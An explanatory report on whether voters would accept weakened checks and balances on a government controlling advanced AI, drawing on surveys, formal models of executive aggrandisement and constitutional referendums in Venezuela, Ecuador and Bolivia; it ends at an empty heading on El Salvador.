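# Would citizens accept weaker checks on a government that controls advanced AI?

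## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

This report asks whether citizens would accept weaker checks on a government that controls advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI able to do much of the work of officials, analysts, police or soldiers. For example, a popular president might ask voters for the power to make law without the legislature and to act without review by the courts, in a country where the tax office, the border service, the police and much of the army run on AI systems that take his orders. No state runs on AI to that degree, but voters have agreed to strengthen presidents before. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) describes how majorities in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia voted between 1999 and 2009 for constitutions that enlarged the president's powers. No known study has asked citizens whether they would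 do the same for a leader who also commanded advanced AI. The evidence comes from studies of related questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

### The executive and the limits on it

The executive is the president or prime minister together with the ministries, agencies and forces under that person's command. Checks and balances are the powers of legislatures, courts and other bodies to block, amend or punish what the executive does. In the United States they include judicial review, congressional oversight and Congress's control of spending. Brookings' *What Americans think about President Trump’s use of executive power* discusses a survey in which Americans say they support all three by wide margins. James Madison made the classic case for checks and balances in 1788, when he wrote that elections are the primary control on a government but that experience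 had shown "auxiliary precautions" were also needed.

A check is a power that someone has to choose to use, so it can lapse without anyone abolishing it. PBS's *Checks and balances aren’t working under Trump, growing majority says* describes a Congress that has mostly done little to push back while the president took over spending and war powers that belong to the legislature.

Checks also work differently where institutions are weak, meaning that the formal rules do not reliably stop money, connections or force from deciding policy. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind countries where a rich, well-organised minority uses bribery and lobbying to get its way far more often than would be expected from its size. A senate in such a country may restrain the president while also protecting the rich. A voter who wants to abolish the senate may object to the people paying the senators, without wanting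 a dictator.

What the hypothetical president is attempting is usually called executive aggrandisement, a term from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). It is one of six forms of backsliding, which she defines as the state-led weakening or removal of any of the political institutions that sustain a democracy. Three forms had become rarer by the time she wrote: the classic coup d'état, in which soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the executive; the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution in one sweep, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992; and open fraud on election day. Executive aggrandisement and two other forms had persisted or spread. In a promissory coup, the plotters claim to be defending democracy and promise early elections. In strategic manipulation, the government tilts an election long before polling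 day, for instance by keeping opponents off the ballot.

An aggrandising leader is already in office and stays there while he weakens the checks one at a time. He takes each step through some kind of vote or lawful decree, so that he can present it as the will of the people. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Her data on coups stop in 2014, so they cannot show whether the decline has lasted. More important for the present question, an aggrandising leader needs a majority, or at least a public that does not get in the way, whereas a coup plotter needs soldiers. Bermeo observes that aggrandisement happens precisely where a majority in favour of it is already taking root. The hypothetical president asks first, so his is a case of aggrandisement, though an unusually blunt one. A group that used AI systems to seize the state without asking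 would be carrying out a coup.

### Three proposals that polls run together

Polls about AI and political power tend to mix three proposals. The first would let an AI system make decisions in place of people. The second would let the government use AI while legislatures, courts and auditors keep their present powers to check the government. The third would remove those checks on a leader who controls the AI. Only the third is executive aggrandisement, and a person can sensibly favour any one of the three and reject the others.

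Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) is a good example of the confusion. The pollster and the survey's sponsor, a think tank called the Heartland Institute, asked 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 about taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over the majority of public policy decisions. Forty-one per cent were in favour and 49% against. A Heartland director saw an "AI strong man mentality" in the results. But a strongman is a person, and the proposal put no person in charge. Someone who says yes because politicians are corrupt might be especially unwilling to give a politician control of the same system. Somebody would have to build the system, set its aims and be able to switch it off, and whoever did so might hold the real power. This is a good argument about where the proposal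 would lead, but it is weak evidence of what the respondents wanted, because the proposal they were given did not mention who would run the AI.

People are much less favorable when asked about particular decisions. In July 2026 a team led by researchers at Rutgers University asked 5,154 US adults about decisions such as hiring, lending, college admissions, parole and which patients to treat first. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make these decisions without human supervision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 26% would let AI assist with parole decisions if a human made the final decision. Rasmussen Reports polled likely voters under 40, while the Rutgers team polled adults of all ages, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

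Handing decisions to AI is closer to technocracy, or rule by experts, than to rule by one man. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a chapter in which Bertsou and colleagues compare AI decision-making with technocracy. They find that experts and AI both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but that AI can make those decisions harder to understand and challenge.

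The American tax service is an example of AI use under existing checks, which can be patchy. An inspector general, a watchdog inside the Treasury, examined five AI systems that help the service select its cases. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of tests on the quality of their data. The service agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). A citizen who approves of this arrangement approves of both the software and the inspector, so we can't infer from her approval whether she would let the president dismiss the inspector.

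The closest standard survey question about freeing a leader from checks does not mention AI. Pew Research Center (2024) asked people in 24 countries about government by a strong leader who makes decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. Majorities rejected it in all but five countries, and a median of 26% were open to it. The *New GPA Report*, from the advocacy group CAP Action, offered respondents in 11 countries a similar leader alongside a system of elected representatives, and asked which was the best way to improve people's lives. This is a harder test of support for such a leader, because people asked about each system separately can be open to both. Neither organisation told respondents what tools the leader would have.

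### What governments do with AI in late 2026

In democracies, most known government uses of AI resemble the tax service's, in that officials use the systems and the usual oversight bodies may inspect them. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that the US government's April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses, more than double the number a year earlier. Some of the newer ones are agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Department of Veterans Affairs has agents that help collect patients' information at its contact centre. The tax service uses agents from the software company Salesforce to process requests. A Salesforce executive says that these agents neither pay out money nor make final decisions, but this is only a vendor's assurance. Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform* reports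 that about 180,000 government employees in Japan have access to a platform whose new agent can write up a meeting, summarise the minutes and circulate them on a single instruction.

The United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, has gone further. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes a service in Abu Dhabi that renews certain licences before anyone applies. It also reports that the emirate's Executive Council first used an AI platform in September to analyse proposals and prepare summaries before its meetings. People still make the decisions there, though the summaries shape what they see. WAM has good reason to make the programme sound advanced, but it describes some of the services as unfinished and human oversight as essential where required.

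Human supervision of government AI can weaken for non-political reasons. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department says cuts make it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews what the AI does (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). But the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, expects federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory discounts run out, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

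None of these reports describes a government in which AI has replaced most officials, police or soldiers, or in which the systems answer to one leader personally. Such a government is still hypothetical. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) lists a loss of human accountability and a shift in the balance of power among the ways AI could damage the foundations of democracy. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI workforces could one day let a small group take over a government without help from other people, and illustrates this with a scenario it labels as made up. Survey respondents also have to imagine such a government, often with little experience of how governments use AI now. In a 2025 Carnegie survey of Californians, reported in *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026),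 4% said AI had significantly improved their access to public services and 37% did not know whether it had improved it.

### Support, tolerance and acquiescence

Citizens can "accept" the loss of a check in three senses. A citizen supports the loss when she wants the check gone. She tolerates it when she would rather keep the check but still votes for the leader who removes it, for example because of his economic policy or because she likes the opposition even less. She acquiesces when she does nothing to stop him, perhaps because she has not noticed.

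Turkey shows how a leader can weaken checks on his power with only the public's acquiescence. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, put about two dozen constitutional changes to a referendum, which required the approval of a majority of voters. In 2014 his government passed a law that let the justice minister appoint members of the High Council of Judges directly and control the board that disciplines judges. Bermeo reports that more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months. The governing party had a majority in parliament and held no popular vote on the law, so it needed only that the public not resist strongly enough to reverse it. Bermeo does not report what Turks thought of the law, so the case is evidence only of how little the government needed from public opinion.

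She does explain why resistance to such steps tends to be weak. Rules about electoral commissions or voter registration seem too obscure to bring crowds into the street. Packing a court is easier to present as a danger, but the people most likely to protest are lawyers and journalists, whom the leader can dismiss as special interests. She concludes that piecemeal changes may meet "only fragmented resistance".

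Surveys measure the three attitudes unevenly. Pew Research Center's question comes nearest to measuring support. YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026) comes nearer to measuring tolerance. It asked 2,255 US adult citizens in February 2026 which actions by a president would be acceptable. Fifteen per cent found it acceptable to dismiss inspectors general without the required notice to Congress, and 62% found it unacceptable. Seventeen per cent found it acceptable to direct the tax service to investigate political opponents. Yet a person can call an act unacceptable and still vote for the president who commits it, so even this question does not fully measure tolerance. Questionnaires barely capture acquiescence, so researchers have to look for it in conduct, such as when people do not protest or officials do not refuse orders.

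### How the experiments work, and why an answer is not a vote

A plain poll question cannot show which part of a complicated case people are reacting to. A respondent who rejects the hypothetical president may object to his contempt for the courts or to the AI, or she may have pictured a politician from the other party. Researchers use survey experiments to separate these reasons.

In a vignette experiment, respondents read a short description in which the researchers vary some detail at random. Half might read that AI systems do the work of the president's tax office and police, and half that civil servants do it, with every other word the same. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the detail. An experiment like this that also randomly varied whether the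 courts can still overrule the president would be close to the study that nobody seems to have run.

A conjoint experiment varies many details at once. Respondents repeatedly choose between two profiles, of candidates or policies, whose features the researchers draw at random. Suppose that 1,000 people each compare five pairs of candidates, making 10,000 profiles, and that half of the profiles include a promise to ignore court rulings. If respondents choose 42% of the profiles with the promise and 58% of those without it, the promise lowers a candidate's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged across all the combinations of other features. The figures would be much the same if about a third of respondents never chose a candidate with the promise over one without it and the rest were indifferent to it, or if everyone minded a little. They therefore don't show that 58% of voters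 would reject such a candidate.

How much a feature matters can also depend on the setting. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment on AI rules in seven countries. Respondents had no clear preference between government and private authority over AI in the workplace, but they favoured government authority when the AI was used in policing.

Even in a well-designed survey, respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion, and their answers change with the political situation. In 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the share of Republicans who endorsed a strong leader willing to bend the rules rose by about 34 points, to 58%. Two years earlier, more Democrats than Republicans had endorsed such a leader. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support strong leaders who bend the rules* reports a similar partisan pattern in answers about whether a president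 may close Congress and govern without it. Answers to questions about constitutions therefore partly reflect opinions about the current president. Some respondents may also engage in what political scientists call preference falsification, which means stating an opinion they do not hold because their true one seems dangerous or shameful. This risk is greater where the government can watch its critics closely.

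In an election, voters choose between candidates and can't vote separately on what each would do to the courts. Someone who tells an interviewer that court-packing is unacceptable may still vote for a candidate who supports it in order to protect her pension. Someone who likes strong leaders in the abstract may also reject the one on the ballot.

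## Formal models of why voters remove limits on a leader

Voters seem to act against their own interest when they help a president escape the legislature and the courts, which exist partly to stop him from stealing from them. Economists and political scientists use formal models to ask whether voters could have a good reason to do this. The modeller assumes what voters and politicians want and know, then works out mathematically what they would do. These models can show when voting for fewer checks makes sense, even for voters who are neither foolish nor fond of dictators, but they cannot prove that real voters reasoned this way.

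### Why checks can make a president cheaper to buy

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a country with a poor majority and a rich, better organised minority. The government taxes everyone's income at the same rate and can give the money to either group. Politicians can also keep some of it as what economists call rents, which include stolen public money and pet projects that do nothing for voters.

In the model, citizens first vote in a referendum on whether the constitution should include checks and balances. They then elect a president and a legislature, which is represented by a single legislator. Candidates cannot commit to a policy, so voters must predict what each would do in office, and the poor elect politicians from their own group. After the election, everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organise. If they have, they can offer the politicians money in return for particular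 policies. Finally, the politicians set taxes, transfers and rents.

Without checks, the president decides everything. Checks let the legislator decide who gets any rents, while the president still sets the tax rate and the transfers. The legislator would keep all the rents, so the president has no reason to leave any. He cares about the poor to some extent, so he gives all the money to them instead. Up to this point, the poor can only gain from checks.

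In the model, checks can hurt the poor once the rich organise to bribe the president. The model assumes that each extra dollar matters less to a politician the more he already has. A president under checks has no rents, so he values even a modest bribe highly and will cut transfers to the poor sharply to get it. A president without checks has already taken enough rents that he values another dollar for himself no more than another dollar for his poor supporters. The rich would have to pay him a full dollar for each dollar he took from the poor, so they would gain nothing and don't bribe him.

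The poor therefore have to choose between a president who always steals and one who never steals but may side with the rich for personal gain. Which is worse depends on how much the first would steal and how likely the rich are to organise.

### Deriving the majority's choice

The derivation needs a few symbols:

- δ is the share of the population that is rich, which is less than half, so 1 − δ is the share that is poor.
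- ȳ is average income. The model sets the size of the population to 1, so ȳ is also total income.
- θ is the share of total income that goes to the rich.
- τ̄ is the highest tax rate the government can impose before people hide their incomes, so τ̄ȳ is the most it can raise.
- q is the probability that the rich organise and can offer bribes.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight a politician puts on his own money. He puts the remaining weight, 1 − α, on the income of a typical member of his group.
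- v(x) is the value to him of x in rents and bribes. It starts at zero and rises more and more slowly. v′(x) is the value of a little more when he already has x.
- R* is the amount of rents that a president without checks chooses to take.

Taking one more unit of rents costs each poor person 1/(1 − δ), because the poor would otherwise have shared that unit among themselves. The president without checks stops taking rents when the gain to him equals his concern about that cost:

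αv′(R*) = (1 − α)/(1 − δ)

The leader taxes at the maximum rate, τ̄, keeps R* of the revenue, and gives the rest to the poor. The poor keep (1 − θ)(1 − τ̄)ȳ of their own earnings after tax and receive τ̄ȳ − R* in transfers, for a total of (1 − θ + τ̄θ)ȳ − R*. Proposition 1 in the paper gives this total divided by 1 − δ, which is the income of one poor person.

With checks and no bribe, the poor have (1 − θ + τ̄θ)ȳ, because nobody takes rents. In Proposition 2, the rich organise, and the outcome depends on whether α is above or below a cutoff, α*. If α is above α*, the president cares so much about money that the rich buy the whole budget. The poor get no transfers and lose τ̄ȳ.

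If α is below α*, he insists on leaving the poor something. The rich pay him a bribe b just large enough to make up for his distaste at the loss L to the poor, so αv(b) = (1 − α)L/(1 − δ). They raise the bribe until one more unit lets them take only one more unit from the poor, which happens when αv′(b) = (1 − α)/(1 − δ). The same condition determined R*, so the bribe equals R*. Dividing the first equation by the second gives L = v(R*)/v′(R*).

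Without checks the poor lose R* for certain. With checks they suffer the loss from bribery with probability q. They therefore vote to drop the checks when

q > R*/(τ̄ȳ), if α is above α*, or

q > R*v′(R*)/v(R*), if α is below α*.

These thresholds come from Proposition 3, the paper's main result. (One line of the proposition has the symbol for a constitution with checks where the wording and the proof require the symbol for one without checks.) Both thresholds lie between zero and one. The poor always drop the checks if bribery is certain and always keep them if it is impossible, so Madison's argument for checks still holds where money can't buy policy.

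### A worked example

Suppose v(x) = √x, average income is 100, the top tax rate is 0.4, the rich earn half of all income, and R* = 10. (The square root breaks one of the paper's technical conditions, but that condition only keeps rents below total revenue, and rents here are well below it.) The poor as a group earn 50 and keep 30 after tax. The government raises 40 in tax. For the square root, v(x)/v′(x) = 2x, so a bribe of 10 costs the poor 20. Total income then divides as follows.

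| | Poor | Rich | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, no bribe | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Checks, with a bribe | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| No checks | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The president gets 10 either as a bribe or as rents, but the bribe costs the poor 20 instead of 10 because the rich keep another 10 for themselves. The poor expect 70 − 20q with checks, where q is the probability of a bribe, and 60 without them, so they drop the checks when q exceeds one half.

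The example falls below α*, because the loss of 20 is less than the whole budget of 40. Here the president's greed doesn't affect the threshold while R* is between 0 and 20, because a greedier president takes more without checks but also lets the rich buy more of the transfers with them. Once R* passed 20, the rich would buy all the transfers and the threshold would be R*/40. Voters facing a president who takes 30 would then need to think bribery more than 75% likely to remove checks.

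The rich can lose income by organising too well. In the example, their expected income is 30 + 10q while the checks stand, so it rises towards 35 as q approaches one half. At that point voters abolish the checks, and the expected income of the rich falls back to 30. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this drop occurs in general. They also show that when α is above α*, a higher top tax rate makes voters more willing to remove the checks, because a bribed president can withhold more money. They suggest this may apply to countries rich in oil or minerals, because those resources are easy to tax.

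### Courts and inequality

Acemoglu and colleagues then add a judge to the constitution with checks. If the judge is honest and catches bribery with probability s, the chance that a bribe gets through falls from q to (1 − s)q. In the example, suppose the rich organise 80% of the time and the court catches 40% of bribes. The chance of successful bribery is then 48%, just under the threshold, and the poor keep the checks. A majority that thinks its courts are useless has more reason to remove the legislature's checks on the president as well, so weakness in one institution can spread to others.

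A judge who always detects bribery but can himself be bribed still gives the poor some protection, because the rich have to pay both him and the president. With the numbers above, the rich would pay each of them 2.5 and take 10 from the poor, who would be left with 60. The poor would have the same amount without checks, so even if bribery were certain, they would have no reason to vote the checks away. This result depends on the judge coming from the poor, because a judge from the rich group would welcome lower transfers and overlook the president's bribe without being paid.

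Inequality has no effect in the basic model. The rich share θ reduces the income of the poor by the same amount with checks and without them, so it cancels out. It begins to matter when a president's greed depends on how well off his supporters are. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let the president maximise (R + b)^β × U^(1−β), where R is his rents, b is any bribe, U is the income of a poor person and β measures his greed. Provided that β is low enough for him to leave the poor something, they drop the checks when

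q > β(1 − θ + τ̄θ)/τ̄

With a top tax rate of 0.4 and β = 0.3, the threshold is 0.525 when the rich have half of all income and 0.435 when they have 70%, so more inequality makes voters more willing to drop the checks. The paper attributes this partly to rents rising with inequality, but its formula implies that they fall. A president of this kind takes a fixed share of what the poor could have had, so he takes less when they are poorer, while the transfers they would lose if he were bribed stay the same size.

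An online appendix repeats the analysis with other forms of checks, such as a legislature that can veto every part of policy, and the main result holds. In a version where the legislature controls spending, guaranteeing the rich some seats can backfire, because their strength in the legislature gives the majority a reason to strip it of its powers.

### If elections stop, or the president stops caring

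The model has one referendum and one presidential election, and it ends once the president has set policy. Because there is no later election for him to rig or cancel, the model omits the danger that worries most critics of executive aggrandisement, which is that a leader no longer constrained by the legislature and the courts will go on to escape accountability to voters.

The omission may matter even though the president in the model never faces re-election. He gives money to the poor because he puts some weight on their income, and Acemoglu and colleagues explain that this weight stands for several things, including his family's economic ties to the poor, his ideology and his concern for his longer-term political career. The family ties might survive the end of free elections, but his career concerns would be much weaker if he could no longer lose office, and weaker still if he commanded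 advanced AI and needed fewer people to govern.

The weight is also essential to the result. In the paper's model, the poor never want to remove the checks if politicians care only about their own money (α = 1). So voters in the model have good reason to remove the checks on a president only if he will go on caring about them.

The paper does not model a president whose loyalty changes, but the example can show how much such a change would matter. Suppose a president who would have stayed loyal under checks has a one-in-three chance of giving the poor nothing once he is free of them. If he gives them nothing, the poor have only the 30 they keep after tax. Their expected income without checks therefore falls from 60 to 50, which is what they have with checks when bribery is certain. At those odds, the poor would not gain from abolishing the checks, however likely the rich were to pay bribes.

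The poor must also judge q correctly. Voters in the model know the true probability, but a president who wants more power has reason to exaggerate the influence of the rich. The rich in the model also have no means of influence except money. If they could threaten an unchecked president with a coup or with moving their wealth abroad, he might give in to them without a bribe, in which case the poor would have gained nothing by abolishing the checks.

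### The survey evidence left out of the final paper

The final version of the paper, dated January 2013, supports the model with accounts of constitutional change in Ecuador, Venezuela and Bolivia. Presidents in all three countries attacked the power of an oligarchy, but Acemoglu and colleagues admit that none of them explicitly said in speeches that checks make presidents cheaper to buy. The working paper, first issued in 2011 and revised in December 2012, also contains a statistical analysis of Latin American opinion.

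Acemoglu and colleagues based this analysis on the 2008 round of the Latin American Public Opinion Project, a Vanderbilt University survey of about 26,000 people in 18 countries. The main question was whether there can ever be sufficient grounds for a president to shut down the congress, and a quarter of respondents said yes. Respondents also said whether they saw the dominant class or oligarchy as the biggest obstacle to progress, and whether they thought the government should reduce inequality.

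According to the model, support for closing the congress should come from the poor and from people who want redistribution, mainly in countries where the rich can buy politicians. The working paper had no direct measure of this influence of the rich. Its preferred substitute was to count that influence as high in five countries that had removed congressional checks on the president since the late 1980s: Bolivia, Ecuador, Nicaragua, Peru and Venezuela. In those countries, 36% of the poorer four-fifths of respondents accepted that a president could have grounds to close the congress, against 34% of the richest fifth. Elsewhere the richest fifth were slightly more willing to accept this, at 23% against 20%.

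With controls for age, education, race and other characteristics, the gap between poorer and richer respondents was 6.3 percentage points larger in the five countries than elsewhere. The gap between people who strongly favoured and strongly opposed government action on inequality was 11.9 points larger. Across the whole sample, among people who blamed the elite, those who wanted redistribution were more supportive of closure. Replacing the five-country grouping with indices of political rights, corruption or stability generally produced effects in the same direction, but many were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

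This is weak support for the model. The five-country grouping assumes part of what needs testing, since it treats the removal of checks as a sign that the rich had captured politics. Respondents in those countries were slightly less likely than those elsewhere to call the elite the biggest obstacle to progress. The authors also expected poor people who blamed the elite to be especially willing to close the congress, but found no such pattern. Several of the presidents had spent years denouncing their legislatures before the survey, so they may have created the attitudes that the model treats as a cause.

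Other studies also link inequality to the loss of democracy. Ryvkin and Semykina (2016), in *An experimental study of democracy breakdown, income and inequality*, set up a laboratory democracy in which subjects invested money and voted on taxes. By majority vote, they could switch to an autocracy that guaranteed efficient investment and equitable redistribution but might seize some of their resources. Groups gave up democracy more often when inequality was higher. The attraction of autocracy in this experiment was redistribution, so the result supports Acemoglu and colleagues' claim about inequality better than their claim about bribes. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, compare many countries and find that inequality is one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion. This finding is also consistent with the bribery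 model, but so are many other explanations of why unequal countries have fragile democracies.

### When the legislature blocks a reform

The bribery model fits presidents who promise to tax the rich. It fits less well where the rich like the president's programme, because they have no reason to bribe the president to abandon it. Many rich Argentines, for example, liked the programme of Carlos Menem, who weakened the country's judiciary in the 1990s while remaining very popular. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023) raise this objection in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* and propose that voters may instead drop checks because the legislature is blocking a change they want. This explanation could apply to reforms of the left or the right.

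In their model, all voters have the same interests. A reform is either good or bad for them, and they know only the probability π that it is good. The executive and the legislature know whether it is good. A reformist politician always proposes the reform, a conservative never does, and an unbiased politician proposes it only when it is good. Voters can see each politician's type and what each proposes.

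Voters then choose between two rules. Under checks and balances, the reform passes only if the executive and the legislature both propose it, and there is no corruption. Under special powers, the executive decides alone and takes rents that cost each voter r. Under either rule, a voter loses an amount a if a bad reform passes or a good one fails.

If the legislature is not blocking anything, special powers change no policy and the voter loses *r*. If a conservative legislature blocks a reformist executive, she learns nothing about the reform from either side's proposal. Special powers gain her *a* with probability π and lose her *a* with probability 1 − π, so her expected gain is *a*(2π − 1) − *r*. If the executive is unbiased instead, she can infer from his proposal that the reform is good, and her gain is *a* − *r*. If an unbiased legislature blocks a reformist executive, the reform must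 be bad, and she would lose *a* + *r* from special powers. A sensible voter therefore considers who is causing the gridlock and whether the reform is worth having, rather than reacting to gridlock alone.

Forteza and colleagues tested this with 243 people at a university laboratory in Uruguay between August and October 2019. After ten training rounds, each subject chose a rule for each of 14 combinations of politicians and proposals. Payment depended partly on these choices, and total earnings ranged from the equivalent of 3.5 to 15.4 US dollars. A wrong policy cost 80 points, while special powers cost 24 points for most subjects and 96 for 46 subjects. The probability that the reform was good was either 0.9 or 0.2. Most subjects read neutral instructions about "rule 1" and "rule 2", so they were not thinking about real presidents.

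The table shows the expected gain from special powers at the lower cost, and the approximate share of subjects who chose those powers. Each share is the sum of the 10.2% who chose special powers when nothing was blocked and the estimated effect of gridlock.

| Situation | Expected gain | Chose special powers |
|---|---|---|
| No gridlock | −24 | 10% |
| Conservative legislature blocks reformist executive, π = 0.9 | +40 | 41% |
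| Conservative legislature blocks reformist executive, π = 0.2 | −72 | 29% |
| Conservative legislature blocks unbiased executive | +56 | 59% |
| Unbiased legislature blocks reformist executive | −104 | 20% |

Gridlock raised support for special powers in every case, including the two where the model predicted it would not. Subjects were about three times as likely to give the executive special powers when a probably harmful reform was blocked as when nothing was blocked, even though the harmful reform made special powers a much worse choice. Support still doubled when the block came from an unbiased legislature and was in effect a warning that the reform was bad.

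Carelessness can't easily explain this. Subjects got about 88% of the comprehension questions right on the first decision of the main stage, and those who made mistakes reacted to gridlock much as the others did. Subjects also chose special powers more often when the loss from doing so was 104 points than when it was 24, whereas random mistakes should become rarer as the loss grows. Many turned special powers down when these would have benefited them, so they weren't simply eager to hand over power. They seem to have reacted to the reform being blocked without giving enough weight to its merits.

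The design may have encouraged this, because subjects had to say in every round whether there was gridlock before they chose. Forteza and colleagues reply that real presidents draw attention to gridlock far more forcefully. That is true, but the experiment still shows only what people do when their attention has just been drawn to gridlock. The finding on probably harmful reforms is the less secure of the two surprises, because it comes from the 65 subjects who faced the low probability and loses statistical significance under a stricter method that allows for similarities among people in the same session. Only 33 subjects read instructions that mentioned a president, citizens and corruption. They chose special powers somewhat less often, but the difference could be due to chance.

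The model also covers only a single period, though Forteza and colleagues suggest that the rents r can stand in for later costs. If special powers let a president entrench himself, r would have to include everything voters lose afterwards. A laboratory subject who loses 24 points faces no comparable later losses.

### When voters cannot tell what a leader wants

Voters in the bribery and gridlock models know what kind of politician they are dealing with. Real leaders rarely announce that they intend to escape the law, and they often weaken checks without a referendum. Some more recent models are therefore meant to explain why voters keep a leader in office after he has begun to weaken checks. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) review these models in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* and sort them partly by whether voters or other institutions are supposed to restrain the leader.

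Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, model a government that carries out a reform which might later allow it to act against the rule of law. Citizens see the reform but are unsure what the government intends, and they must decide whether to replace it. As an illustration with figures that are not from the paper, suppose a voter gains 10 from faster courts if the government is sincere and loses 50 if it uses the new powers to put itself above the law. She should keep the government as long as she thinks the chance of bad faith is below one in six. A government with authoritarian aims therefore benefits from starting with a reform that a sincere government might also have chosen.

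A voter in this position may firmly oppose authoritarian rule and still vote for a leader who is moving toward it. Either she misjudged him when she tolerated the reform, or she judged the odds correctly and was unlucky. By the time his intentions are obvious, the powers that could have stopped him may be gone. The uncertainty also hurts honest governments, since voters may punish a useful reform because it resembles a dishonest government's first step.

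Voters may also judge a leader against a reference point, the conduct they expect of him, as Grillo and Prato (2021) assume in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*. In their model, when he challenges a democratic norm, voters dislike it but also expect worse from him next. If he then stops short of the worst, he exceeds their lowered expectations and gains support.

For example, suppose that voters rate the health of their democracy out of ten and expect an 8. The president talks of closing the legislature, so they now expect a 4. He then only limits its power over the budget, which they rate at 6. They have lost 2 points from the 8 they first expected, but they feel that they have gained 2 because they feared a 4. People who care most about democracy feel the most relief, so a leader can become more popular because citizens oppose what he threatened to do.

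This only works if citizens are uncertain enough about what the leader wants, because a threat would not change voters' expectations if they already knew exactly how far he would go. Grillo and Prato mention parties without clear programmes as one source of such uncertainty. They also conclude that mass polarisation should make mild violations of democratic norms rarer and severe ones more common.

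The two models imply different tactics. A leader who wants to hide his intentions should begin with something that looks harmless, while one who wants to lower expectations should begin with something alarming and then partly retreat. In either case, his approval ratings after the first step are a poor guide to what voters think of unchecked power, because voters may approve of him out of trust or because they had feared something worse.

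## Votes in which limits were removed, kept or restored

Real voters have faced the choice that the models describe, but rarely in such a simple form. A referendum on a new constitution combines dozens of changes, and some leaders have removed checks without holding a referendum.

### Constitutions aimed at an oligarchy

Before the referendums in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia, voters had seen presidents promise change and fail to deliver it. Ecuadorians elected Abdalá Bucaram in 1996 to reverse free-market reforms, but he turned to austerity, and street protests drove him out within a year. Acemoglu and colleagues call this pattern the "politics of betrayal". These reversals gave voters reason to suspect that the rich bought off their presidents after every election, which is the fear behind the bribery model.

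Hugo Chávez, a former officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidency in 1998. He wanted to replace a democracy that, he said, "only responds to the interests of the oligarchical sectors". His constitution abolished the upper house, moved law-making powers to the president, and allowed the legislature to grant him almost unlimited power to rule by decree. In December 1999, 72% of voters approved it, though more than half of those registered did not vote.

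Five years later, Chávez's supporters in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32. Five judges resigned in protest, which brought the number he could nominate to 17. After Venezuelans turned against his party and the opposition won the legislature in 2015, the court blocked the new legislature's laws, and in 2017 it briefly claimed the legislature's powers. In 2024 the electoral authority declared Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, re-elected without publishing the detailed count. The opposition had collected copies of the tally sheets, which showed that he had lost heavily.

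Rafael Correa, who became president of Ecuador in January 2007, told his supporters that they had "won the elections, but not power". He said power belonged to economic interests, the banks, the old parties and the media connected to the banks. In April, 82% of voters agreed to elect a convention to write a new constitution. Correa's party won 80 of the 130 seats, and the convention began by dissolving congress. In September 2008, 64% of voters approved the new constitution, which gave the president control of monetary policy, let him dissolve the legislature once in a term and call new elections, and allowed him to run again.

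Elections in Ecuador stayed competitive, unlike those in Venezuela. Correa's legislators abolished presidential term limits in 2015, but he left office in 2017, and the next year 64% of voters chose to restore the limits. Correa had asked for a stronger presidency to free the country from the banks, but the office's other new powers later passed to his opponents. Guillermo Lasso, a conservative former banker, used one of them in May 2023 to dissolve the legislature while it was trying to impeach him.

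In Bolivia, Evo Morales's party had a majority in the constitutional assembly but not the two thirds it needed to write the text alone, so it had to accept a two-term limit instead of the unlimited re-election it wanted. Leaders of the Aymara, one of the country's large indigenous peoples, called the old system by a word meaning roughly "rule by whites", so the elite they wanted to dislodge was racial as well as economic. In January 2009, 61% of voters approved the constitution, which ended the supermajority requirement for confirming officials such as the ombudsman and the members of the electoral court. A law passed in early 2010 let Morales appoint five supreme court judges and ten members of the constitutional tribunal.

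The share of Bolivians satisfied with their democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 41% in 2007 and 50% in 2009, the year of the referendum. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the rise from 2005 to 2009 and suggest that removing checks strengthened people's belief in democracy. But most of the rise came before the referendum and must have had another cause, perhaps the election of the country's first indigenous president.

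### El Salvador under Nayib Bukele

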